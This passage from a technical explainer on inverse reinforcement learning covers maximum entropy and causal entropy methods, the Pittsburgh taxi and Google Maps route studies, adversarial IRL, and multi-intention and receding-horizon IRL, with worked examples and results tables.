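| Never uses the two-bridge route | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Never uses the one-bridge route | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.56 |
| Maximum entropy | 61.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 0.90 |

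The first two rule out a route altogether, which the average gives no reason to do.

The general solution comes from a standard technique for maximising under constraints. One adds a multiplier θ for each feature and a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, and maximises

−Σ P(ζ) · log P(ζ) + θ · (Σ P(ζ) · f(ζ) − f̃) + λ · (Σ P(ζ) − 1)

Setting the derivative for each path's probability to zero gives log P(ζ) = θ · f(ζ) + λ − 1. The probability of a path is therefore proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features:

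P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. The multipliers θ act as reward weights, and θ · f(ζ) is the path's total reward. Paths with equal rewards get equal probabilities, and a path with one more unit of reward than another is e (about 2.7) times as probable. In the bridge example, θ is −0.83, so each bridge multiplies a route's probability by 0.43. The formula doesn't need a separate β because scaling the weights has the same effect.

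### Fitting the weights

Fitting the weights turns out to be maximum likelihood estimation. The logarithm of a demonstrated path's probability is θ · f(ζ) − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the model's expected feature totals. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient of the log likelihood is therefore

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) · f(ζ)

or the observed totals minus the expected ones. If the model crosses more bridges than the driver did, the learner lowers the weight on bridges. Starting from a weight of zero in the example, the model expects one bridge per trip where the driver averaged a half, so the gradient is −0.5. A step of that size brings the expected number down to 0.68, and further steps bring it to 0.5. At that point the gradient is zero and the feature totals match.

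When each action has only one possible outcome, the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum of the log likelihood that is lower than the global maximum. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that the action-by-action models lack this property. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for matching totals still applies, but only to a learner that draws its paths at random from the fitted distribution. In the example, a navigation device that always recommended the most probable route would never recommend crossing a bridge, so its totals would not match the driver's.

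### Counting visits without listing paths

A city has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues computed the expected number of visits to each state under their model and multiplied it by the state's features. This takes two passes through the road network.

The backward pass starts from the states where a path can end and works out the total weight of all the ways to continue from each state:

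Z(s, a) = exp(r(s)) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Z(s′)

Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a)

The first sum is over possible next states and the second is over actions. The probability of an action is its share of the weight, Z(s, a)/Z(s). Suppose every route in the three-route example has a total reward of zero. The point where routes 1 and 2 split then has a weight of 2, because two routes continue from it, while route 3 has a weight of 1. Drivers at A therefore take the shared road with probability two thirds, which removes the label bias.

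The forward pass starts at the origin and moves the expected visits D along the roads, one step at a time:

D(s′, t+1) = Σ D(s, t) · P(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Here the sum is over current states and actions. Two thirds of the drivers reach the split and divide evenly, so each route gets one third. Adding up the visits over all steps gives the totals used in the gradient. The 2008 paper prints this step with the state indices swapped, so the visits to a state depend on the roads leading out of it, and drivers on a one-way street are counted as moving the wrong way. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), has a forward pass that works.

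Even with the indices corrected, the published algorithm only approximates the visits. Snoswell, Singh and Ye showed this in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and Ziebart confirmed it to them. Their exact version considers each step of a path separately, multiplying the total weight of all beginnings that reach a state by the total weight of all endings that continue from it. To handle demonstrations of different lengths efficiently, they pad the shorter ones with visits to a dummy state with no reward. In their experiments, the exact algorithm learned better rewards than the approximate ones.

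### The taxi study

Route choice suited the method because drivers often want something other than the fastest route. Ziebart and colleagues cited earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 recorded routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner.

For the main study, Ziebart and colleagues recorded the positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks, covering over 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the positions to a map, cut the record into about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too circular. They used 20% of the remaining trips for training and kept 7,403 for testing.

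The researchers treated the map's more than 300,000 road segments as states and the more than 900,000 transitions between them as actions. The 22 features recorded how many miles of a route were in each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and how many turns of each kind it contained. The researchers learned one set of weights for all destinations and all 25 drivers, so the weights describe the drivers' average preferences. To save computing time, they compared each recorded route with a limited set of reasonably good routes instead of every possible one.

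They compared the method with three others. The first always predicts the fastest route. The second, maximum margin planning, looks for weights under which the recorded routes score better than all alternatives by a margin. It works poorly when drivers are inconsistent. The third is the action-by-action model, which they used to predict either its most probable route or the route with the highest total reward under its learned weights. The table gives the average share of each route's distance that the method predicted correctly, the share of trips for which it predicted at least 90% of the distance correctly, and the average log probability of the recorded routes.

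| Method | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-by-action, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-by-action, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. But most of the improvement came from learning the drivers' costs at all. The action-by-action model gained 4.9 percentage points of distance over the fastest route, and maximum entropy added another 1.5. The two action-by-action rows show label bias, since the model's most probable route predicted less accurately than its lowest-cost route.

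The advantage in log probability is larger. If the logarithms are natural, a typical recorded route was almost three times as probable under maximum entropy. It is unclear how well this carries over to new trips, because the paper's text describes these routes as training data, while the table's caption describes them as withheld.

The learned costs are easy to interpret when converted into seconds of driving. For instance, each additional road segment added the equivalent of 1.4 seconds, which discourages routes made up of many short roads.

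In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the trips and added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate weight for each road segment. This version matched 82.6% of the distance drivers travelled, against 72.5% for the fastest route. Given the destination, it also predicted 93.2% of 55,725 decisions at intersections, against 86.2% for the best model based on drivers' past choices at the same intersection. A model of that kind has little data for intersections where it has seen few trips, whereas weights learned on one road apply to similar roads elsewhere.

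### Predicting where a driver is going

A model of routes can also infer an unknown destination. By Bayes' rule, after a driver has gone from A to B,

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) · Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination)

where each Z is the total weight of all paths between the two points. The ratio rises if the driver has come closer to a destination and falls if the driver has moved away. Suppose two destinations, one east and one west, are equally probable, and the best route to each costs 10. The driver then goes west at a cost of 2, which leaves the western destination 8 away and the eastern one 12 away. If we count only the best routes, the ratios are e² and e⁻², and the probability of the western destination rises from 50% to 98%.

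Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 1,881 trips without giving the model a list of possible destinations. After 10% of a trip, its estimate of the destination was off by 6.7 kilometres on average. The best version of Predestination, an earlier system that assumes people drive efficiently, was off by 7.7. After 60%, Predestination was slightly more accurate, at 4.5 kilometres against 4.7, but the new model was more accurate again after 90%. Taxi drivers' destinations are hard to predict because they visit many more places than other drivers do.

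### When outcomes depend on chance

In the taxi study every turn led where it should. For problems with uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues proposed multiplying each path's weight by the probability of the chance events along it:

P(ζ) ∝ exp(θ · f(ζ)) · Π P(s′ | s, a)

They presented this as an approximation for when chance has little effect on behaviour. When chance matters more, its predictions can be badly wrong. Suppose a demonstrator can choose a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that yields +4 or −4 with equal probability. The gamble is also worth 0 on average. The safe path has a weight of e⁰, or 1, the winning path ½ · e⁴, or 27.3, and the losing path ½ · e⁻⁴, or 0.01. The model therefore predicts that the demonstrator will gamble about 96% of the time.

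It also predicts that the gamble will succeed 99.97% of the time, because the formula mistakenly treats luck as something the demonstrator can choose, subject to a penalty. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this penalty a "log cost". For an event with a probability of one half, the penalty is log 2, or 0.69, which is small if the prize is large.

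The error carries over to the inferred rewards. If a demonstrator takes each option half the time, the path model can fit that behavior only by overvaluing the safe action by 3.3, so the learner would mistake indifference for a strong dislike of risk.

Snoswell and colleagues later derived the formula more rigorously. Among the distributions that match the feature totals, the formula gives the one closest to the environment's own probabilities. Here "closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The closest distribution can still differ from the environment's probabilities, as it does in the gamble.

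### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved the problem by changing which entropy to maximise. The entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, given what the demonstrator knows at the time:

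H = E[−Σ γᵗ · log P(aₜ | sₜ)]

Maximising this, while still matching the feature totals, leads to a softened version of the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The ordinary Bellman equation uses the highest Q-value in the next state. The "soft" version replaces this maximum with the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the Q-values, which is slightly higher and rises with the number of good options. Soft Q-values assume that the demonstrator keeps choosing imperfectly, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's Q-values assume optimal choices after the first action. Rust's economic model of sequences of choices also uses soft Q-values.

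The gamble's two outcomes are worth 4 and −4, so its soft Q-value is ½ · 4 − ½ · 4 = 0, the same as for the safe action. The demonstrator now chooses each action half the time. The new equations average the values, whereas the 2008 backward pass averaged their exponentials, which let the large prize dominate.

When each action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, both methods give the same answer. In the example with three routes, the shared road leads to two equally good options, which raises its soft value by log 2. Drivers therefore choose it twice as often as route 3, and each route again has probability one third.

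Fitting works as before. The learner solves the soft equations for its current weights, compares the expected feature totals with the observed ones, and adjusts the weights.

### Neural networks and adversarial training

Under the maximum likelihood view, the reward does not have to be a weighted sum of hand-picked features. A neural network can compute it, and training raises the rewards of states that the demonstrator visits more often than the model predicts. Gleave and Toyer note that the maximum entropy argument no longer justifies the method when it uses a neural network, although the method seems to work well in practice.

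Planning remains the bottleneck, because the expected visits change with every adjustment. Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2016, estimates them from sampled paths. It draws paths from a distribution q that is easy to sample, and gives each path a weight of

exp(R(ζ)) / q(ζ)

where R(ζ) is the path's reward under the current estimate. The weights correct for paths that q produces too often or too rarely. Since the estimate is poor if q seldom produces good paths, the method improves q with a few steps of reinforcement learning after each change to the reward. It never has to solve the planning problem completely.

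Adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues published in 2018 and tested on the simulated ant, sets two networks against each other. One is a policy π that tries to imitate the demonstrator. The other is a classifier that receives a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the demonstrator:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The classifier learns f, and the policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). This reward favors actions with a high f and includes a bonus for varied actions, as in maximum causal entropy.

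If training succeeds completely, the classifier can no longer tell the demonstrator's behavior from the learner's, and D is one half everywhere. Then f(s, a) equals the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. That probability reflects both what the demonstrator wants and how the environment works. To separate these influences, the method needs further assumptions, such as that the reward depends only on the state and that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome.

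Good performance on a standard test does not prove that such a method has learned a reward, either. Gleave and Toyer point to a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop well if it gets the same positive reward at every step until it falls. Some IRL programs use networks that can only produce positive rewards, so they can appear to succeed on this task whatever they learn from the demonstrations.

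### From Pittsburgh to Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, returned to route choice on a road network of about 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million. For driving worldwide, their system predicted 49.6% of routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for a baseline that used travel times with hand-tuned penalties, a relative improvement of 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they tested in a smaller set of cities, the improvement was 24%.

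At this scale, Barnes and colleagues ran into a problem with summing over all paths. The number of paths grows with their length while the weight of each one falls, and if the number grows faster than the weight falls, the sum is infinite. Suppose every road leads to three others and costs 1. Each extra step multiplies the number of paths by 3 and the weight of each by 0.37, so the total weight of paths of a given length grows by about 10% per step. If each road costs 1.2 instead, that total shrinks by about 10% per step, and the sum is finite. They proved exactly where this threshold lies for any network, and chose training settings carefully to keep the sum finite.

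They also proposed a compromise called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP). It considers all paths for a fixed number of steps and assumes the single best path after that. A horizon of one step gives the action-by-action model, and an unlimited horizon gives maximum entropy. With a horizon of ten steps, RHIP predicted routes most accurately and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The table gives the percentage of routes predicted exactly in the nine test cities, first with a simple weighted sum of features and then with the richest reward model, which combines a neural network with a separate reward for every road segment.

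| Model of choice | Driving, simple reward | Driving, richest reward | Two-wheelers, simple reward | Two-wheelers, richest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-by-action | 45.2 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 55.5 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 50.1 | 49.1 | 54.9 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 | 55.6 |

The action-by-action model did about as well as maximum entropy, and better for two-wheelers, so label bias made little difference to the predicted routes. RHIP's lead over the next best method was also small. The paper calls it statistically significant, but the p-values were 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. A richer reward, by contrast, added about five percentage points under every choice model.

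Some of those extra rewards had nothing to do with what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so fitting the model to their routes gave the gated segment a large positive reward. That improves the directions, but the reward can't be read as a list of preferences, because it also compensates for errors in the learner's model of the world.

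Another problem is that the demonstrations came from people who had the app's navigation switched on, and some of them presumably just followed its directions. Their trips are evidence of what the app recommended as well as of what they preferred.

### Maximum entropy in 2025 and 2026

Maximum entropy is still a standard part of the subject. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) teaches it and warns that the simple path formula holds only when the current state and action fully determine the next state.

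Recent research has made the fitting simpler and clarified what it can recover. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the observation that, without further restrictions, setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability solves the problem. If a demonstrator chooses a₁ 80% of the time and a₂ 20%, the rewards are −0.22 and −1.61. The soft value of the state is then log(0.8 + 0.2), which is zero. Since the same is true of every state, the future-value terms in the equations are zero, and the model reproduces the 80% and 20% exactly. Any classifier that predicts the demonstrator's actions can therefore supply a reward that explains them perfectly.

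Many other reward functions explain the demonstrations equally well, so the method requires the designer to fix one quantity in each state, such as the reward for doing nothing or the average reward over all actions. Only one reward function then remains, and the learner can find it with ordinary regression.

In simulations, the method estimated rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, a 2020 method that relies on a single action whose reward is known. With 200 demonstrations in which that action was rare, the method's mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 demonstrations in which the action was more common, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. Both methods used adversarial IRL to estimate the demonstrator's policy and discarded the reward that adversarial IRL produced.

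The quantity the designer fixes has to come from knowledge of the problem. The choice doesn't affect comparisons between two policies in the same environment, because every reward that fits the demonstrations gives the same difference in value between them.

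## Demonstrators with different aims: Babes and colleagues, 2011

Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of reward weights to all 25 taxi drivers. But the same person may drive carefully to the shops one day and rush to a meeting the next, and a single reward function fitted to both trips may describe neither. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011; the first author is often cited as Babes) introduced a method that sorts unlabelled demonstrations by aim and infers a reward function for each aim. The method repeatedly solves ordinary IRL problems, using a simple algorithm that the paper also introduced.

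### Maximum likelihood IRL

The algorithm, maximum likelihood IRL, searches for the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, θ · φ(s, a), and that the demonstrator makes a separate Boltzmann choice at every step.

The search for the best weights follows the slope of the likelihood, so the likelihood must change smoothly with the weights. The ordinary Bellman equation gets in the way because it contains a maximum, whose slope jumps when a different action becomes the best one. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average, weighted by the Boltzmann probability π of each action:

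Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′)

They set β to 0.5. The weighted average for two actions with Q-values of 1 and 0 is then 0.62, below the maximum of 1. The soft Bellman equation of maximum causal entropy instead gives a value above the maximum, in this case 1.31.

The algorithm starts with random weights, applies the equation 100 times to get the Q-values, and adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the log likelihood. For one recorded action, that direction is

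β · (∇Q(s, a) − Σ π(a′ | s) · ∇Q(s, a′))

where ∇Q lists how much a Q-value changes with each weight. Roughly speaking, a weight rises if the recorded action leads to more of that feature than the average action would, and falls if it leads to less.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues illustrated this with one walk across a 5 by 5 grid with puddles. The features were ground, puddle and goal, and the walker took a shortest path that missed every puddle. The algorithm gave the goal the highest weight and puddles the lowest. Under these weights, the path had a probability of about 17%. Someone who doesn't mind puddles could also have taken this path by chance, but the algorithm selects the explanation that makes the path more probable. It doesn't measure how uncertain that explanation is, which matters when the evidence is a single walk.

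### Whether the calculation settles

Applying the ordinary Bellman equation repeatedly leads to the same Q-values whatever the starting estimates. If two sets of estimates differ by at most 1, they differ by at most γ after one round, so the differences shrink toward zero. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues noted that nobody knew whether their version would converge too. They avoided the problem by stopping after 100 rounds, which always gives a definite answer.

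Littman had known since 1996 that the Boltzmann average can enlarge differences between Q-value estimates. Suppose β is 1 and one of two actions has a Q-value of 0. Raising the other's Q-value from 2 to 3 raises the average from 1.76 to 2.86, an increase of 1.10. A discount factor of 0.98 reduces this to 1.07, which is still larger than the original change of 1, so a difference between two sets of estimates can grow from one round to the next.

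Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, published the first example in which this calculation has two solutions. In their example, which has only two states and two actions, the calculation can settle on either of two sets of Q-values for some values of β, depending on where it starts. The same reward weights can therefore give a demonstration two different likelihoods. Of 200 randomly generated problems, three had more than one solution, and the calculation failed to finish within 1,000 rounds on eight.

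Asadi and Littman proposed a replacement called mellowmax:

mm(x) = (1/ω) · log((1/n) · Σ exp(ω · x))

Here n is the number of actions and ω takes the place of β. Mellowmax is smooth and never enlarges differences, so there is always exactly one solution. They suggested using it for IRL and named the 2011 algorithm among those that might benefit.

*Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) offers another remedy, which is to let β grow without limit from round to round, and proves that the calculation then converges to the optimal values. For IRL, however, this brings back the jumps in slope that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues wanted to remove.

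### Sorting demonstrations by aim

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assumed that each demonstration follows one of at most K aims, each with its own reward weights. The learner could run IRL on each group separately if the demonstrations were already grouped by aim, or work out which reward function best explained each demonstration if the reward functions were given. It is given neither, so they used expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for data with missing labels. EM starts with random guesses and alternates between two steps.

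The expectation step computes the probability that demonstration i follows aim j:

z(i, j) = ρ(j) · Π π_j(a | s) / Z

Here ρ(j) is the estimated share of demonstrations with aim j, the product runs over the recorded actions, and Z makes the probabilities for each demonstration add up to 1.

The maximisation step updates the shares and the reward weights:

ρ(j) = Σ z(i, j) / N

θ(j) = the weights that maximise Σ z(i, j) · log P(demonstration i | θ)

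Both sums run over the N demonstrations. The second line is maximum likelihood IRL, except that each demonstration is weighted by the probability that it has that aim. A demonstration whose aim is uncertain therefore contributes partly to several reward functions.

For example, suppose two walkers each pass three puddles. The first avoids all three, and the second avoids two and steps in the third. The current guess is that people with aim A avoid a puddle 90% of the time, people with aim B avoid one 50% of the time, and the aims are equally common. The first walker's record has a probability of 0.729 under A and 0.125 under B, so this walker has aim A with probability 85%. The second walker's record has probabilities of 0.081 and 0.125, so this walker has aim A with probability 39%. The maximisation step then raises A's share to 62% and searches for rewards under which people with aim A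 avoid puddles 89% of the time and people with aim B 73%.

Each full round of EM raises the likelihood of the data or leaves it unchanged. But EM can stop at a local maximum, as the first author acknowledges in the thesis *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014).

The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the aim behind a new demonstration, multiplying each aim's share by the probability of the new actions under that aim's reward function. A short demonstration may be enough, because the learner only has to choose among aims it has already found.

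### Three experiments

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested maximum likelihood IRL on demonstrations with a single aim. They used a smaller version of Abbeel and Ng's grid, with 16 by 16 squares divided into 16 blocks. They compared the algorithm with six others, including feature matching and maximum entropy. With 30 or more demonstrations of up to 60 steps, maximum likelihood IRL earned the most reward. Maximum entropy lagged behind, and they attributed this to the short demonstrations.

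Vroman reran the test for the thesis and found that policy matching, which tries to reproduce the demonstrator's action probabilities, did about as well as maximum likelihood IRL. The result for maximum causal entropy is hard to interpret because the method ran for only 100 iterations, while the others ran for 1,000.

The second experiment used the puddle grid again, with demonstrations from two walkers. One walker always avoided puddles and supplied five demonstrations, while the other ignored puddles and supplied seven. The algorithm could use up to five clusters, but it found only two distinct policies, and the other three clusters were copies of them. It assigned the clear paths to the right walker. One path by the walker who ignored puddles could have come from either, and the algorithm gave it a 0.3 probability of belonging to the walker who avoided them.

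For the third experiment, one person drove a simulated car on a highway in four styles:

- The "safe" driver avoided collisions and stayed on the road.
- The "student" avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road.
- The "demolition" driver hit every car and stayed on the road.
- The "nasty" driver hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road.

The algorithm sorted unlabelled recordings of all four into up to six clusters. It then received a new recording by the student and had to drive to suit the student's aims. It did much better than a learner that used only the new recording, and better than one that pooled all the recordings and fitted a single reward function.

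Vroman's thesis gives figures for a version with 12 recordings and five clusters. Compared with the student's own policy, clustering with maximum likelihood IRL lost 0.32 in value, clustering with maximum causal entropy lost 0.44, and pooling lost 1.45. But when Vroman used five other algorithms in the maximisation step, four of them lost more than pooling. Sorting the demonstrations therefore helped most when the algorithm for inferring rewards maximised a likelihood, as EM requires. The test was fairly easy, because the new recording came from a style that the learner had already seen.

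### Acting on the average reward

A new recording may leave several aims possible. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had the learner act on the average of the inferred reward functions, weighted by their probabilities:

r′(s, a) = Σ P(aim j | new demonstration) · r_j(s, a)

By the mean-reward theorem, the best policy for this average has the highest expected reward. That policy can be a sensible compromise between the aims, or it can suit one and ignore the others. Suppose a driverless car must choose a speed for a passenger who is in a hurry with probability 60% and nervous with probability 40%.

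| Speed | Reward if hurried | Reward if nervous | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Medium | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Slow | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The car drives at medium speed because that speed is worth only 2 less to each kind of passenger than their favourite. If medium speed were worth only 3 to each, the car would drive fast, which is worth nothing to a nervous passenger.

Averaging two drivers' weights may not produce a compromise when they put opposite weights on the same feature. Suppose a collision is worth −1 to the safe driver and +1 to the demolition driver. If the two are equally probable, the weights cancel and the learner becomes indifferent to collisions, though neither driver is. If the safe driver has a probability of 60%, the average weight is −0.2, and a learner whose reward depends only on collisions avoids them as strictly as the safe driver would.

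In the 2011 method, the probabilities express uncertainty about one person, which the learner can reduce by watching for longer. If the probabilities were instead shares of a population that a machine serves all at once, 40% of the people would certainly get the outcome they like least. This difference would matter for a machine that learns from people with different moral values.

The average also depends on the scale of each reward function, which behaviour alone does not reveal. In the case where medium speed is worth 3, doubling the nervous passenger's rewards and halving that passenger's β would fit the same behaviour. But the average for driving slowly would rise from 4 to 8, so the car would drive slowly instead of fast.

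Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used the same β for every cluster, so their method infers larger rewards for people who choose more consistently. Suppose one group picks its preferred option out of two 95% of the time, and another group, which prefers the other option, picks it 75% of the time. With β at 0.5, the inferred gaps in reward are 5.9 and 2.2. The less consistent group's option has the higher expected reward only if that group's probability is above 73%, even if its members care just as much and are only more distracted.

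A model with a single noise level can wrongly attribute a careless demonstrator's behavior to a different aim. In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) let demonstrators' consistency vary separately from their aims. Their model pairs each of several reward functions with each of several noise levels, and scales all the reward functions to the same size. They proved that if the learner knows the environment and every state is reachable from every other, long enough demonstrations determine the rewards, the noise levels and how common each combination is in this model.

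They applied the method to 140 migration tracks from 79 white storks, and used a standard model-selection criterion to choose a model with four reward functions and three noise levels. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a group that flew southwest, and older birds to one that tended to stay in the north. If a learner averaged rewards scaled in this way, more consistent groups would no longer get extra weight, but it would assume that every group's preferences were equally strong, which cannot be determined from the tracks.

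### Choosing the number of aims

The 2011 method requires the designer to choose the maximum number of aims, and it works only with discrete states. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) points out the second limit in discussing a 2020 project by Yang and colleagues, who used the method to group students by learning behaviour. They described each situation with 17 discrete features.

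Using five clusters for two walkers did no harm in the puddle grid, but other methods are more sensitive to the number chosen. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) tested Ess-InfoGAIL, a neural-network method in which the designer fixes the number of aims, on simulated robots. They scored how well its groups matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. For a hopping robot with three true aims, the score was 1.00 when the designer specified three, 0.58 for six and 0.42 for twelve. For a pushing task with six true aims, it was 0.90 for six, 0.74 for three and 0.62 for twelve.

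Their own method, CoMI-IRL, first groups demonstrations by how similar the movements are and then learns a reward function for each group. It doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and it recovered the true groups perfectly on three of five tasks. On a task where a robot arm reached for targets, it found twelve groups instead of six, because the arm could reach each target with its elbow bent either way.

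Mone and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a user can then choose how the arm moves. But it describes what the demonstrator wanted less accurately, because the true reward depended only on the position of the fingertip. Combining the reward functions of the two elbow positions brought the result closer to the true reward.

Bayesian methods can instead put a prior on the grouping itself. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, built on Choi and Kim's 2012 method, which uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of groups. The sampler updates the group assignment of one demonstration at a time. The demonstration joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size times the demonstration's likelihood under that group's reward function, or starts a new group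 with probability proportional to a constant α times its likelihood under a newly drawn reward function.

Katupilla and Lakshminath warned that fitting one reward function to a mixed pool gives an average that "represents nobody". On a 10 by 10 grid with coloured objects, their method sorted 20 demonstrations perfectly into two types, but the reward weights it recovered were poor by the paper's own measure, so a learner can tell people apart without knowing accurately what they want. When scaled to length 1, the recovered weights were on average 1.36 away from the true weights, while two unrelated sets of weights would be about 1.41 apart.

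With three types of demonstrator, the method found the right number of groups on one grid but put many demonstrations in the wrong group. That grid contained no blue objects, so demonstrators who liked blue and disliked red could only avoid red. On a second grid that had all the relevant colours, the sampler kept merging two of the types because their paths overlapped too much. A learner cannot separate different aims if they lead to the same behaviour in the environment where it observes them.

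### Aims that change during a demonstration

All these methods assume that a demonstrator keeps the same aim throughout. In 2015, Nguyen, Low and Jaillet dropped this assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*. Their model adds a probability of switching from one reward function to another in each state, and an extended EM algorithm estimates these switching probabilities along with the rewards. If the switching probabilities are all zero, the method reduces to the 2011 one.

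They tested it on the routes of 59 Singapore taxis with the same origin and destination. The model found two aims, driving straight to the destination and making a detour along certain roads. Drivers on a detour tended to keep that aim at low speeds and switch to the direct aim at high speeds. The 2011 method also learned two reward functions, but both described driving straight there. The new model gave the recorded routes a higher likelihood, but this is weak evidence in its favour because those routes included the ones used for fitting, which a more flexible model normally fits at least as well.

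Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, tested whether aims change suddenly or gradually. In their model, the probability of the next aim depends only on the current one. It predicted the movements of mice in a labyrinth better than an earlier model in which the rewards changed smoothly over time. They also defended choosing the number of aims by hand, saying it lets researchers decide how finely to distinguish between aims.

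A mouse's next aim may also depend on how long ago it last drank. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) estimated the current aim with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of earlier steps. They first tested it on a simulated walker that became more likely to give up each time it met a barrier. The network's estimates followed this hidden build-up of frustration and switched sharply after repeated encounters with barriers.

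They then used recordings of ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points, where water was available at most once every 90 seconds. With three reward functions, the model separated looking for water, returning home and exploring. It also gave withheld recordings a higher likelihood than an earlier method with a memory of only a fixed number of steps did. The comparison may overstate the new model's advantage, because the network that estimates the aim at each step receives that step's action as an input.

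If aims can change at any moment, a learner can explain almost any behaviour by inferring enough changes of aim. Sheng and colleagues therefore penalised rapid switching in the labyrinth. In recordings of people operating a robot arm remotely, their method found four phases: approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and staying idle. The first three are usually steps towards a single goal, such as putting a cup on a shelf. A separate reward function for each phase can therefore describe how the operator did the task without identifying it.

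## Planning only a few steps ahead: MacGlashan and Littman, 2015

A single reward function can also describe how someone does a task without identifying what they want from it. In *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (2015), MacGlashan and Littman introduced a method that tends to learn this kind of reward function, although their aim was to save computing time.

MacGlashan and Littman contrasted imitation learning, which needs no planning but may fail in unfamiliar states, with intention learning, their name for IRL followed by planning. An intention learner has to plan both during training and when it acts, and some designers choose imitation because planning takes too long. Receding horizon IRL lets a designer pick a point between the two by setting how many steps ahead the agent plans.

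### Looking h steps ahead

A receding horizon controller plans h steps ahead, takes the best first step, and then plans again from its new position. Its values come from a version of the Bellman equation that counts down to zero:

Qʰ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · Vʰ⁻¹(s′)]

Vʰ(s) = max Qʰ(s, a)

V⁰(s) = 0

The last line means that nothing beyond the horizon counts. In the grid with mud, this changes what the robot does at the starting square, even with the true rewards:

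| Horizon | Q-value of going right, through the mud | Q-value of going up, round the mud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −3 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 6 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 6 | 0 |
| 4 steps | 6 | 7.29 |

If the robot plans two or three steps ahead, the only path it finds to the goal goes through the mud, so it takes that path. If it plans only one step ahead, it avoids the mud but has no reason to prefer one plain square to another.

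A short-sighted agent therefore needs different rewards to take the detour, and receding horizon IRL searches for them. For a horizon of one step, it is enough to reward the robot for entering each square with the true reward plus the discounted value of being there:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 |
| Bottom row | 6.56 (start) | 6.00 (mud) | 10.00 (goal) |

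The robot now goes up for a reward of 7.29, right for 8.10, right again for 9.00, and down for 10. It only has to look one step ahead, because the rewards now contain the information it would otherwise get by planning further.

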